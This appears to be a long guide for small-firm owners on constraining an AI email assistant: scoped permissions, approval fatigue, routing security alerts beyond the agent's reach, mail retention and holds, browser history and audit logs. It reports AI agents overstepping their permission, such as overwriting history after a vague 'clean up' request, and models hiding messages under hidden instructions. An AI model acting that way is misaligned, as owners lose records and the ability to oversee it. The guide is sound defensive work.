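One of these scenarios shows how overreach can also leave a firm with incomplete records. The task is to change an employee's manager in the company system. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel software, which sends notifications and writes to the audit log. A powerful tool writes directly to the database and bypasses that process. An agent that picks the second tool may finish the task correctly and without meaning to hide anything, yet leave much less evidence of the change. An owner should therefore withhold tools that bypass normal record-keeping, even if they can't delete anything.

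### Permission for one task at a time

A scope permits a whole type of action, so with the send scope, the assistant can confirm a payment to the supplier but can also write to anyone else about anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should decide at each tool call whether the agent may act, instead of relying on one broad credential issued at the start.

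In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe PAuth, a system they built that works this way. (OAuth is the standard apps use to request scopes.) The user submits a task in ordinary words, and each service involved uses a language model to work out which calls the task should produce, including details such as amounts and recipients. Services sign the values they return, so another service can check where a value came from without trusting the agent. If the agent makes a call that doesn't fit the task, the service asks the user before going ahead.

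Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. If the card company reports a balance of $400, the bank accepts a payment of $100 to that company but rejects a payment of $101, or a payment of $100 to anyone else. An ordinary scope could not express this limit in advance, because the amount depends on the balance.

In tests, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. It let all 100 legitimate tasks run without interruption when their wording was complete. With the original, sometimes vaguer wording, 71 ran without interruption and the other 29 triggered a question to the user. The researchers wrote the fuller wording themselves, so 71% is probably closer to what a busy owner would see.

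The instruction "Reply to the supplier about invoice 212" implies no deletion, so a system like PAuth should stop the agent if it tries to delete the thread. With "Tidy up my inbox", the service has much less to check the agent's actions against. The owner would have to state a rule, such as archiving newsletters older than a month, or answer a lot of questions. The tasks in which an agent is most likely to delete too much are also the hardest to describe precisely. A firm also can't adopt PAuth on its own, because the services that receive the agent's calls have to support it.

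Permissions can also be limited in time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving each agent a small permanent set of rights and letting it borrow more for a limited period, within bounds the owner has set. Borrowing uses up part of the agent's budget, and some operations or combinations are always forbidden. The proposal has no experimental results yet, but an owner could use it to block permanent deletion by putting that operation on the forbidden list.

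Following a rule called the Agents Rule of Two, one of the combinations the proposal forbids is untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally, all in one session. The system multiplies the cost of borrowing a right by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of these three that the agent would then have. The multiplier is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would give the agent all three. An assistant that has read the firm's inbox has seen private information and text from strangers, so it could not send or move mail in the same session. A person, or a separate session that had not read the inbox, would have to do that. This would be inconvenient, but it would stop a stranger's email from directly causing a deletion.

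### Asking a person to approve each action

Most owners cannot use these systems yet, and may instead rely on the agent to ask before it deletes anything. This approach is weak because people get used to saying yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

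A high approval rate could simply mean that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous one. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

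Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and an owner protecting the firm's mail might pay more attention. Still, the drop over a session is a bad sign for any arrangement in which someone approves dozens of small actions a day.

People are more careful when approving a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that an assistant should show the owner one list of the messages it proposes to delete, with senders and subjects, at the end of each day instead of asking about each message.

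In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, but had not given it permission to overwrite the history of those changes. A request to clean up an inbox leaves similar doubt about what the user has permitted. The check does help protect records, because its standard rules include blocking attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

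Owners should also find out whether their agent still asks for approval before it acts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would replace individual approvals by default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Given the test results, this may well be an improvement, but an owner who expects to review every deletion beforehand would need to change the setting.

### Browsers, separate accounts and delayed deletion

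Scopes and tool lists limit an agent only when it acts through them. Google describes scopes as an app's requests to work with a user's data, but an agent clicking in the owner's logged-in browser makes no such request. An owner who grants narrow permissions therefore also has to keep the agent out of that browser.

The firm could give the assistant its own account and forward copies of the mail it needs. The originals stay in the owner's mailbox even if the assistant deletes its copies. This works for both agents that click and agents that call tools, as long as the owner's account is not signed in on the same machine. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that every agent should have a dedicated identity. The drawbacks are that the assistant cannot sort the owner's inbox and can still delete mail from its own Sent folder.

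Delegated access, where one account can open another's mailbox, solves the sorting problem. It also keeps the owner's password, other services and any administrator role away from the assistant. But it does little to limit what the assistant can do in the mailbox. In Gmail, a delegate can read, send and delete mail.

If the assistant must work in the owner's mailbox, tool-only access is the better choice because it can rule out permanent deletion. The assistant gets no signed-in browser or saved password, so it can do only what its tools allow. This may prevent some tasks on old websites, but it should limit email work very little. The main email services offer tools, and agents that use tools now perform about as well as agents that use a browser.

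The firm can also separate the decision to delete from the deletion. The assistant labels a message "to delete", and a person, or a scheduled job running under another account, removes it two weeks later. A person approving 300 deletions at once may not read the list any more carefully than the testers read their prompts. The delay doesn't depend on anyone paying attention on a particular day, but it helps only if someone realizes the message is still needed before the two weeks are up.

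The small firm could start with an assistant that can only read and send messages, and sort them itself for a few weeks. If the firm then wants help with sorting, it could add a tool that can archive messages and apply the firm's own labels, but cannot apply the system labels for Trash and spam. The owner would delete the labelled messages every two weeks and keep the assistant out of the signed-in browser.

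## Sending security alerts where the agent cannot dismiss them

An assistant that can't delete anything permanently can still keep a security alert from its owner. Suppose someone signs in to the small firm's mail account at night from an unfamiliar computer. The provider emails a warning to that same account, and early the next morning the assistant archives it along with the newsletters. The owner could still search for the warning, but has no reason to.

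An alert sent only to the account it concerns is weak evidence, because whoever controls the mailbox can archive or delete it before the owner sees it. When Google began sending sign-in alerts to Android phones, Android Authority's *Google now sending you log-in notifications to keep your account secure* (2016) already called the earlier reliance on email problematic.

### What defenders learned from human intruders

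MITRE's catalogue lists two groups, APT42 and Scattered Spider, that deleted login notices and security warnings. CrowdStrike's *Defending Against CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER with Falcon Shield* reports that two more groups have removed security emails from victims' mailboxes since October 2025, and that one of them also used inbox rules to suppress later warnings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign by SCATTERED SPIDER* reports that in one case, emails meant for a victim went to an address Scattered Spider controlled.

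Defenders concluded that they need a record, kept outside the mailbox, of deleted security notices. MITRE ATT&CK recommends forwarding mail data and events to a separate server as quickly as possible. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) advises firms on Google Workspace to log the deletion of security notices, and calls targeted deletion "intentional evasion, not normal email behavior".

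That inference is weaker when an assistant sorts the mailbox, because the assistant may routinely delete notices. The owner should tell it to leave all security notices alone, so that a deleted one still stands out. The assistant may lose or misapply that instruction, so the owner also needs a second copy of each alert.

### Why an assistant misjudges alerts

Security notices often look routine. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2022) examines 72 emails that real services send after a sign-in. About 65% had neutral subject lines, typically something like "New login", and only 23% had alarming ones. About 8% contained an unsubscribe link, so an agent told to clear routine notifications could easily mistake them for marketing.

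An assistant might also remove a genuine warning because it looks like a scam. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), all the language models tested spotted suspicious elements in a phishing email that imitated a Facebook notice about a sign-in from a new device. But Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, warn that language models used alone often mislabel legitimate emails as phishing.

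Tests of AI systems that review security alerts have had mixed results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts, and both of its mistakes were real attacks that it dismissed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a language model was good at removing false alarms but often closed alerts about real attacks. That model had access to the events behind each alert and details such as the user's role and usual hours, whereas an inbox assistant may have only the email.

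A successful action also doesn't mean that the assistant chose the right message. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 email and office tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. Newer models may do better, but an "archived successfully" entry would still not show that archiving was correct.

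The assistant's instructions also affect which messages reach the owner. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six models sort a 20-message inbox under a hidden instruction discouraging them from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. They measured how much more often a model held back important messages on that topic than other important messages. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no difference in nearly every version of the test. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 72 percentage points when the prompt permitted this behaviour and still about 20 points when the prompt forbade it. The test shows that a vendor's hidden instructions can change what an owner sees, and that models differ greatly in whether they comply. It doesn't show that assistants hide warnings unprompted, because the researchers planted the instruction and the topics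 were not security alerts.

### Giving each alert a second destination

The owner should first list the alerts the account produces. Google's *Respond to security alerts* names three triggers: important actions such as a sign-in on a new device, suspicious activity such as an unusual number of sent emails, and blocked attempts at actions such as viewing stored passwords. The list should also include alerts from the firm's bank, accounting program and other services, which the office mailbox probably receives too.

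Each alert needs to go somewhere the agent has no access to, such as another mailbox, a phone or a colleague. Google's *Review security notifications* says Google uses an account's recovery details to report every sign-in from a new device. Google's *Protect your account if there's unfamiliar activity* says it may also show a prompt on Android devices that are already signed in. Microsoft's *What happens if there's an unusual sign-in to your account* says Microsoft sends an email and a text message after a sign-in attempt from a new place or device. It says only that Microsoft "may" contact all of the user's alternate addresses and numbers, so the owner should test whether it does.

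Some destinations that seem separate are still within the assistant's reach. A mail app on the owner's phone shows the same office mailbox that the assistant sorts, so an alert the assistant archives also disappears from the phone's inbox. A recovery address doesn't help if it forwards to the office mailbox or if the assistant also sorts the recovery mailbox.

Providers also keep lists of security events that the owner can check when an alert seems missing. The periods in the table come from Google's *Review security-related activity*, Microsoft's *What is the Recent activity page?* and Google's *About the alert center*.

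| Where the alert or event appears | How long it lasts | What the agent must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery mailbox or second person's mailbox | Until someone deletes it | Access to that mailbox |
| Prompt or text message on a phone | Until someone dismisses or deletes it | Control of that phone or its messages |
| Google's security activity page | 28 days | The owner's signed-in session |
| Microsoft's Recent activity page | 30 days | The owner's signed-in session |
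| Google Workspace alert center | About 10 years, unless an administrator deletes the alert | An administrator role |
| Microsoft 365 Alerts page | No period given in Microsoft's guide to alert policies | A role that can manage alerts |

The activity pages also help owners check suspicious alerts. If an alert appears to come from Google but the page shows no matching event, Google warns that the alert might be fake. Microsoft's page is less complete, because it leaves out some activity and may show only the first of several sign-ins from the same device and place. GaryJE (2025), a user of Microsoft's support forum, complained that it listed only the last two or three successful sign-ins. Microsoft also lets users delete some types of recent activity, which is another reason to keep the agent out of the owner's browser.

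These pages go back only about a month, so the owner could check them every two weeks, when reviewing the messages the assistant has labelled for deletion.

### Keeping administrator alerts in a separate console

Google's alert center and Microsoft's Alerts page collect warnings about the whole firm. An assistant without an administrator role can't open Google's, and Microsoft uses roles to control who can see and manage each category of alert. Administrators can set both services to email alerts to people they choose. These emails should go to a mailbox the assistant doesn't sort, or keeping alerts on a separate page loses much of its value.

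The emails matter because the consoles can hide some alerts. Google's *View alert details* says the default list hides alerts about blocked suspicious logins, though Google still emails them if an administrator has turned those emails on. Microsoft is previewing rules that hide common harmless alerts from its console without stopping the emails.

Microsoft 365 has a built-in alert for new inbox rules that forward or redirect mail. It covers only some ways of creating a rule, so someone should also check the list of rules. Microsoft lists this alert under its enterprise plans, so a small firm on a business plan should find out whether its plan includes the alert.

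### Protecting filters, forwarding and recovery details

A mistaken filter is worse than a mistaken archive because it can hide every later alert of the same kind instead of just one. The assistant should therefore not have the settings scope or any tool that edits filters or forwarding. This restriction matters even if the assistant seems good at managing filters, because it could misread a message and build a working filter based on that mistake. In tests by Singh and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 80% of the tasks involving filters but only 36% of those that involved reading messages.

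MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2021) notes that in some systems, an administrator can create a single rule that changes or deletes messages across the whole organisation, including notices about security incidents.

The assistant also needs to be blocked from changing recovery addresses and phone numbers, since that would change where alerts go. Google's and Microsoft's activity pages record these changes, so the owner can check for any that nobody in the firm made.

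Google's *Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail* (2023) describes an identity check for anyone who creates or edits a filter, adds a forwarding address or turns on IMAP, which lets other mail programs connect. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that adding a Gmail delegate can also trigger a check. If someone fails the check, Google sends a critical alert to the user's trusted devices.

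This check can't replace a narrow grant, because Google asks for it only when a session looks risky, and an assistant working in the owner's usual browser may not look risky. In 2023, it also didn't cover firms whose staff signed in through certain outside identity systems. A failed check may block the change for seven days, but Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action* says the user can make the change without verification after that. Owners should therefore deal with these critical alerts within seven days.

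### Recording who dismissed an alert

When someone closes an alert, the firm should record who did so, when and why. Microsoft's console offers some help, since an administrator can assign an alert to a person and mark it as in progress or resolved. Google's has a "Last updated" column, but a reviewer can't use it to tell when someone closed an alert. Google's *Use the alert center* explains that the column ignores changes people make to an alert's status, severity or assignee.

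A small firm could keep a register of alerts in a file that the assistant can't edit. Each line would list the alert, the time, the decision, and the name of the person who made it. The assistant could label an alert in the inbox as "security", but only a person could close it. If the assistant has its own account, a dismissal under the owner's name is less likely to be the assistant's work. The firm can use the provider's audit log, covered in a later section, to help check the register.

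### Testing with a harmless sign-in

The owner can test the arrangement by signing in from a device that the account has never used, such as a colleague's laptop. The steps are:

1. Write down where the alert should arrive, then sign in and note the time.
2. Check each destination, and look for the sign-in on the provider's activity page.
3. Sign out of the borrowed laptop and let the assistant sort the inbox as usual.
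4. Check that the second copy is still there and that its recipient noticed it.

If the activity page shows the sign-in but no alert arrived, the problem is probably in how alerts are routed. If neither appears, the provider may not have treated the sign-in as unusual. Markert and colleagues found it hard to predict when services would send a notice, and received fewer notices on accounts with two-factor authentication. A single test that produces no alert is therefore a reason to try again with a different device.

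Administrator alerts need their own test. On Google Workspace, changing the password of a spare account should produce a password-change alert. Google warns that notices of Gmail alerts can take up to four hours, so a short delay doesn't mean the test failed. On Microsoft 365, a new or edited alert policy can take 24 hours to start working.

Microsoft also provides a "Send test email" button for incident notifications. The button tests only whether the email arrives, so the owner still needs a real event to test detection. If alerts don't arrive, Microsoft suggests checking the junk folder, the firm's email security product, and mail rules that might be moving the messages. The owner should repeat the tests after changing the assistant's tools or permissions.

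### How many alerts a person can handle

People may not act on an alert even when it reaches them. Markert and colleagues ran a study with 229 people, some of whom received a notice about a sign-in they had not made. Only 22% of those who should have changed their password did so. More than 90% of participants expected services to send such notices, but the researchers warned that sending one for almost every sign-in contributes to fatigue.

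The assistant's own sign-ins can also trigger warnings. Microsoft says it may mark activity as unusual when a user lets an app sign in, and a cloud browser may look like a new device. After a few weeks of warnings about the assistant, the owner may dismiss one about an intruder. Giving the assistant its own account keeps most of its warnings separate from those about the owner's account.

Where the service allows it, the firm should send alerts straight to someone's phone for sign-ins from new devices, changes to passwords or recovery details, new forwarding rules, newly connected apps and new administrators. These events should be rare in a small firm and can do a lot of damage. Phone notifications also seem to get more attention than email. In 2016, 9to5Google reported Google's finding that users were four times as likely to review an Android notification as an email. Reports of spam and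 other routine warnings can wait for a weekly check of the console.

Microsoft lets administrators cap the number of emails an alert policy sends each day, but a low cap could prevent an important alert from being emailed. If alerts make the owner's phone ring several times a week, the owner would do better to find out what is causing them, which may well be the assistant, than to mute them.

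## Keeping deleted mail and cleared histories recoverable

After an alert or a supplier's phone call, the owner may need to read a message that is no longer in the mailbox. Microsoft and Google both keep deleted mail for a while in places the user can't see. How long depends partly on settings the firm has to choose before the deletion, and Microsoft's default can be as short as two weeks.

### How Exchange Online deletes a message

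Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, can take a deleted message through four stages:

1. An ordinary deletion moves the message to Deleted Items, a folder the user can see. The standard policy in Microsoft's *Default Retention Policy in Exchange Online* has no rule for clearing this folder, so the message stays there until someone removes it.
2. Emptying Deleted Items, or pressing Shift+Delete on a message anywhere else, moves the message to a hidden area called Recoverable Items. The user can still get it back with Outlook's Recover Deleted Items command.
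3. If the user removes the message from that recovery list as well, Exchange moves it to a subfolder called Purges. Users can't see this subfolder, but an administrator can recover messages from it.
4. When the retention period ends, Exchange erases the message.

Microsoft's documentation uses "soft delete" only for the second stage, so a message still in Deleted Items doesn't count as soft-deleted.

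The retention period for the hidden stages is 14 days by default, and an administrator can extend it to 30. Messages sometimes last up to a week longer, though this isn't guaranteed, because the program that clears them processes each mailbox once every seven days, according to Microsoft's *How retention age is calculated in Exchange Online*.

The third stage depends on a setting called single item recovery. If it is off and the mailbox is not on hold, a user, or an agent with the user's full rights, can permanently erase a message from the recovery list. If it is on, they can only move the message to Purges, where it becomes an independent record as long as the agent has no administrator role. According to Microsoft's *Recover deleted messages in a user's mailbox in Exchange Online*, single item recovery is on by default for new mailboxes and must be on before the message is deleted. Before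 giving an agent access, an administrator should check that the setting is on and that someone has the Mailbox Import Export role needed for recovery.

The administrator should also extend the retention period from 14 days to 30. Under the arrangement suggested earlier, the owner reviews the assistant's work every two weeks. If the assistant permanently deleted a message just after one review, the 14 days could run out just as the next review began.

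Organisations can also shorten the time messages stay in Deleted Items. The University of Texas at Austin's *Recover Deleted Email* says that messages stay there for 30 days and then in Recoverable Items for another 14, after which there are no user-specific backups to restore them from.

### How Gmail deletes a message in an organisation

Gmail keeps a deleted message in Trash for 30 days, then removes it automatically. The user can remove it sooner by emptying Trash or clicking "Delete forever". Either way, Gmail gives the removed message a hidden label, "^deleted", and the user can no longer see or recover it. Google's *Retain Gmail messages with Vault* explains that Gmail then keeps the message for at least 30 more days.

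During the first 25 of those days, an administrator can restore the message to the user's mailbox. The administrator chooses a range of dates, not individual messages, and the restored mail can take several days to appear. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* lists deleted drafts, spam and labels among the things this tool can't restore. An owner might therefore recover the messages an assistant removed but not the labels it used to sort them.

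Firms with Google Vault, a tool for keeping and searching company data, can find the message for as long as Gmail keeps it. They can export it from Vault but can't restore it directly to the mailbox. The administrator's restore tool is therefore better for resuming work after a recent deletion, while a Vault export is enough if the owner only needs to know what the message contained.

### A message removed on 1 March

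Suppose the assistant removes the email in which it promised to pay the supplier on 1 March. The table shows who could still find the email on three later dates. An "investigator" is someone with legal-search and hold rights, through either Microsoft eDiscovery permissions or Google Vault privileges. In the rows with a hold, the hold was in place before 1 March and covers the email.

| What happened on 1 March | 10 March | 1 April | 1 May |
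|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365: moved to Deleted Items, default settings | User, administrator, investigator | User, administrator, investigator | User, administrator, investigator |
| Microsoft 365: moved to Deleted Items, with a hold | User, administrator, investigator | User, administrator, investigator | User, administrator, investigator |
| Microsoft 365: permanently deleted, default settings | User, administrator, investigator | Nobody | Nobody |
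| Microsoft 365: permanently deleted, with a hold | User, administrator, investigator | Administrator, investigator | Administrator, investigator |
| Gmail: moved to Trash, default settings | User, investigator | Administrator, investigator | Nobody for certain |
| Gmail: moved to Trash, with a hold | User, investigator | Administrator, investigator | Investigator |
| Gmail: permanently deleted, default settings | Administrator, investigator | Nobody for certain | Nobody |
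| Gmail: permanently deleted, with a hold | Administrator, investigator | Investigator | Investigator |

A "permanently deleted" message has been emptied from Trash in Gmail or moved to Recoverable Items in Microsoft 365. Microsoft's default retention period for the message in Microsoft 365 ends on 15 March, and the weekly clean-up should remove it by about 22 March. If someone had also removed the message from the recovery list, the user couldn't find it on 10 March, but an administrator still could.

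In Gmail, a message moved to Trash on 1 March leaves Trash on 31 March. The administrator can restore it until 25 April, and Gmail may erase it from 30 April. If the assistant empties Trash on 1 March, the administrator can restore the message only until 26 March, and Gmail may erase it from 31 March. The table lists "nobody for certain" where the 30 days have only just ended, because Google promises a minimum and doesn't say exactly when it will erase the message.

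Under the default settings, moving a message to Trash instead of deleting it permanently makes a bigger difference on Microsoft 365 than on Gmail. On Microsoft 365, a message in Trash lasts indefinitely, while a permanently deleted one lasts about two weeks. On Gmail, permanent deletion gives the firm a month less to recover the message.

Someone can still recover the message in every row on 10 March. An owner who finds a message missing should therefore have a hold placed on the mailbox that day and investigate afterwards. A new hold at Microsoft can take up to 240 minutes to take effect. A hold placed on 1 April would be too late to save the message that was permanently deleted from Microsoft 365 under default settings.

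### Choosing between a hold and a retention rule

A litigation hold in Microsoft Exchange keeps everything in a mailbox, including messages the user has purged. If someone changes a message's text, subject, attachments, addresses or dates, Exchange first saves a copy of the original where users can't see it. This preserves the original wording even if the assistant has permission to change mail.

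Microsoft's *Place a mailbox on litigation hold* says the mailbox needs an Exchange Online Plan 2 licence, or a Plan 1 licence with a separate archiving licence. An administrator can make the hold indefinite or set its length in days, which Microsoft counts from when a message arrived or was created. A 90-day hold would keep an email sent on 27 February until 28 May, but would not protect an email from last year that the assistant deleted yesterday, so an indefinite hold is safer during an investigation.

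In Google Vault, a hold also lasts until someone removes it. Google recommends holds for investigations and legal disputes affecting particular people, and retention rules for routine protection. A retention rule might keep all mail for 365 days after it was sent or received, even if the user deletes it. A rule like this is the better everyday choice for a small firm with an assistant. It should cover the owner's mailbox and any account the assistant has, so that it also keeps mail the assistant deletes from its own Sent folder.

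Mistakes in these rules can destroy records the firm wanted to keep. A custom rule overrides the default rule even when it is shorter, so a firm that keeps all its mail indefinitely could lose some of it by adding a 90-day rule for one group. Some rules also erase messages that the user never deleted, so it is safer to choose the option that erases only messages users have already deleted. Google's *How retention works* warns that a badly configured rule can erase data immediately and irreversibly, and recommends testing new rules on a small group.

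Lifting a hold also needs care. Microsoft delays the removal of any hold by 30 days, which gives administrators time to recover anything they still need. But when a Google hold ends, Vault may immediately erase anything the user deleted more than 30 days earlier, unless another hold or a retention rule covers it. The firm should export what it needs before releasing a Google hold.

None of this protects the mail from someone who can change the rules, and an assistant with administrator rights may be able to lift a hold or shorten a retention period. Google's Vault FAQ says that an audit log records attempts to change a retention period and that nobody can remove those entries. Microsoft lets an administrator apply a Preservation Lock to a retention policy, which prevents anyone from later taking a mailbox out of that policy. A small firm would usually do better not to give the assistant administrator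 rights than to use a lock, since a lock also prevents the firm from correcting its own mistakes.

### What holds and retention rules miss

Drafts are the largest gap for a firm that approves the assistant's emails before they go out. A user who discards a Gmail draft can't recover it, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, and an administrator can't restore it either. The draft stays searchable in Vault for only 30 days, even under a rule that keeps all mail indefinitely. Exchange doesn't save earlier versions of messages in the Drafts folder, even under a litigation hold. If the owner approves a draft and later disputes what the assistant sent, the approved text may be missing from both services. The owner should keep copies of important drafts where the assistant can't edit them.

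In Exchange, permanently deleting a user-created folder destroys the folder even if the mailbox is on hold. The messages inside move to Recoverable Items, so the firm can get them back, but it may no longer know which project or supplier they were filed under. The firm could rebuild the folder structure from a monthly list of folders.

The mail hold doesn't necessarily cover the invoices that the assistant files in a shared drive. Gmail rules don't cover attachments saved to Drive, which follow Drive rules, or files that a message only links to. Without a Drive rule or hold, a file becomes unavailable to Vault as soon as someone deletes it from Drive's trash, though an administrator may be able to retrieve it for 25 days. People and agents can still edit a file under a Drive hold, but the hold keeps every version if the file is one of Google's own document types.

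Storage limits can end Exchange's protection early. Recoverable Items normally has a warning limit of 20 GB and a maximum of 30 GB. If a mailbox without a hold reaches the warning limit, Exchange removes the oldest items first, even if their 14 days aren't over. A hold raises the limits to 90 GB and 100 GB (Microsoft's page on litigation holds gives the maximum as 110 GB). At the maximum, users can't delete anything more, and Exchange can't save the originals of edited messages or add entries to the mailbox's audit log. An administrator should check the size of Recoverable Items from time to time, especially if an assistant handles many large attachments.

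Some of the missing mail may have moved to an archive mailbox, which is worth searching too for old deletions. According to a Microsoft notice republished by PUPUWEB (2025), starting in January 2026 Exchange was to move the oldest items, including Recoverable Items, to the archive whenever the main mailbox passed 96% of its quota. The move requires an archive mailbox with free space.

Vault's protection also depends on the user's licence and account. If a user loses their Vault licence, holds no longer protect their data, which may be deleted immediately. Deleting a user's account deletes everything that retention rules were keeping for it, although Google blocks the deletion while a hold is in place. A firm that stops using an assistant should therefore suspend or archive the assistant's account instead of deleting it. Vault comes with Business Plus and several larger editions, and some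 other customers can buy it separately.

### What personal accounts offer

Many sole traders give an assistant access to a personal account, which has no administrator. In personal Gmail, a message stays in Trash for 30 days. After that, or after someone empties Trash, the user can't recover it, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. SlashGear's *How To Recover Deleted Emails From Gmail (Even If You've Emptied Trash)* says recovery is sometimes possible even then, but users shouldn't rely on it, because Google's instructions rule it out.

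Google says that completely deleting data generally takes about two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month, and that encrypted backups can last up to six months. Those backups are for disaster recovery, and users can't search them.

Personal Outlook.com accounts keep deleted mail recoverable for about 60 days, compared with Gmail's 30. Messages stay in Deleted Items for 30 days, and the user can then recover them for another 30. Outlook.com may empty Deleted Items whenever the user signs out, which starts the second period early, so the user should turn that setting off.

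In both services, a user's own rights control everything that user can see, and no administrator can see more. Someone with a personal account should keep copies of important mail in a second account that the assistant can't open. The recipient's copy of sent mail is another fallback.

### Browser and activity histories

Browser histories are much easier to lose than mail. Chrome lists pages visited in the last 90 days and has no equivalent of Recoverable Items for entries the user removes. Google's *Check or delete your Chrome browsing history* explains that if users are signed in and sync their history, deleting it on one device also deletes it on their other devices, so the owner's synced laptop is not a backup for the office computer.

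Google may also save activity in the user's account, on a page called My Activity, which is separate from the browser's history. Google's *Delete your activity* notes that activity may remain in the browser after the user deletes it from My Activity, so an investigator should check both. But an assistant working in the user's signed-in browser can clear both, just as the user can, so neither is an independent record of what it did. My Activity can also delete entries automatically after a period the user chooses, and some Google products don't save anything there.

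On computers that a firm manages, an administrator can forbid users to delete browser history in Chrome and Microsoft Edge by setting the AllowDeletingBrowserHistory policy to false. A security checklist reproduced in Tenable's *Ensure 'Enable deleting browser and download history' is set to 'Disabled'* recommends this setting for Chrome because deletion makes it easier to hide visits to unauthorised or malicious sites. STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024), a copy of security requirements for US government systems, counts it as a fault if the setting is missing.

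The policy prevents ordinary clearing, including by an agent using the browser's menus, but it doesn't make the history a reliable archive. Microsoft's *Enable deleting browser and download history* warns that Edge may still drop old entries, and that the history remains in files on the user's computer. So the agent must not have access to those files. In Edge, the policy also turns off history sync, has no effect on phones, and doesn't apply to profiles signed in with a personal Microsoft account.

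The administrator should also check for a policy that clears browsing data on exit. In Edge, that policy overrides the ban on deleting history, so the browser deletes its history whenever it closes. In Chrome, the ban takes precedence, according to Google's *Automatically delete Chrome data from devices*.

These measures help only if the agent's browsing is recorded in the history, which varies by product. Chrome's auto browse feature, which lets Google's Gemini model carry out tasks on websites, leaves entries. Venkat reports in *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* that Chrome's history page now lists the pages Gemini visited separately from those the user opened. This helps investigators because an ordinary history doesn't show whether a person or an agent opened a page.

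OpenAI made the opposite choice in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Willison quotes the company as saying that Atlas did not add pages visited in agent mode to the browsing history. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* says that Atlas history doesn't transfer automatically to another browser.

Google's separate Gemini Agent, which works from the Gemini website, requires users to turn on the Keep Activity setting, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. The agent is available only to personal accounts, so no administrator can manage that record. For work accounts, Vault holds can at least protect prompts and responses in the Gemini app from deletion.

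Since vendors change these details often, the owner should test the product the firm uses. The owner can ask the agent to open a harmless page that nobody in the firm has visited, then look for it in the browser's history and the account's activity page. If it appears in neither, the owner can't infer anything about what the agent did from an empty history after an incident.

### The cost of keeping deleted records

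A firm that keeps all its deleted mail also keeps private messages, job applications, medical notes and passwords that people had good reason to delete. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR limit how long a firm may keep personal data that it has no purpose for. Google has given privacy as its reason for not storing deleted mail beyond the 25 days in which an administrator can restore it.

Deletion is sometimes the right response to a mistake. If the assistant sends a customer's medical details to the wrong colleague, both may delete the message at once, but a hold will keep it in each mailbox the hold covers. Microsoft calls such a leak data spillage. An administrator can remove the message from a held mailbox only by lifting the hold, and Microsoft advises consulting the firm's legal or records staff first. If a Preservation Lock applies, the message can't be removed.

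Recovering a deleted message can also expose the rest of the user's mailbox. Petri's *Recovering Deleted Email with New Exchange Online Cmdlets* describes how administrators used to give themselves access to a whole mailbox to restore one item. Microsoft now provides commands that search deleted items by subject and date without opening the mailbox. Firms should use these commands and decide in advance who may run them and for what reasons.

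For these reasons, and because of the cost of storing and searching the data, Google advises against placing a hold on a whole organisation. A small firm could keep mail for a year from the few mailboxes its assistant uses, tell the affected staff, and place a hold only when something has gone wrong. The one-year period is a judgment rather than a legal standard. It is long enough to cover most invoice disputes, but some firms are legally required to keep certain records longer.

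A recovered message doesn't show who deleted it. Outlook's recovery list has a "Deleted On" column, which gives the date when the message left Deleted Items or was permanently deleted, but no column for the person or program responsible. The owner needs the service's audit log to identify them, and its entries may expire long before a message on hold does, so someone should also export the audit entries for the deletion when the owner places a hold.

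## Using the service's audit log, and telling agent from user

The provider's audit log can usually show which account deleted an email and when. It may also show whether the assistant or the account's owner deleted it, depending mostly on how the firm gave the assistant access.

### How a service writes an audit entry

To delete a message, the assistant sends the mail service a request, either by calling a tool or by clicking the delete button on the website. The service checks that the account has permission and then deletes the message. In Microsoft 365, the server that takes an action usually also generates the audit entry, according to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators. Other Microsoft 365 services then collect these entries into a single log for the organisation.

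Because the assistant only makes the request, the server can write an accurate entry even if the assistant's software crashes, leaves the step out of its own log or records it incorrectly.

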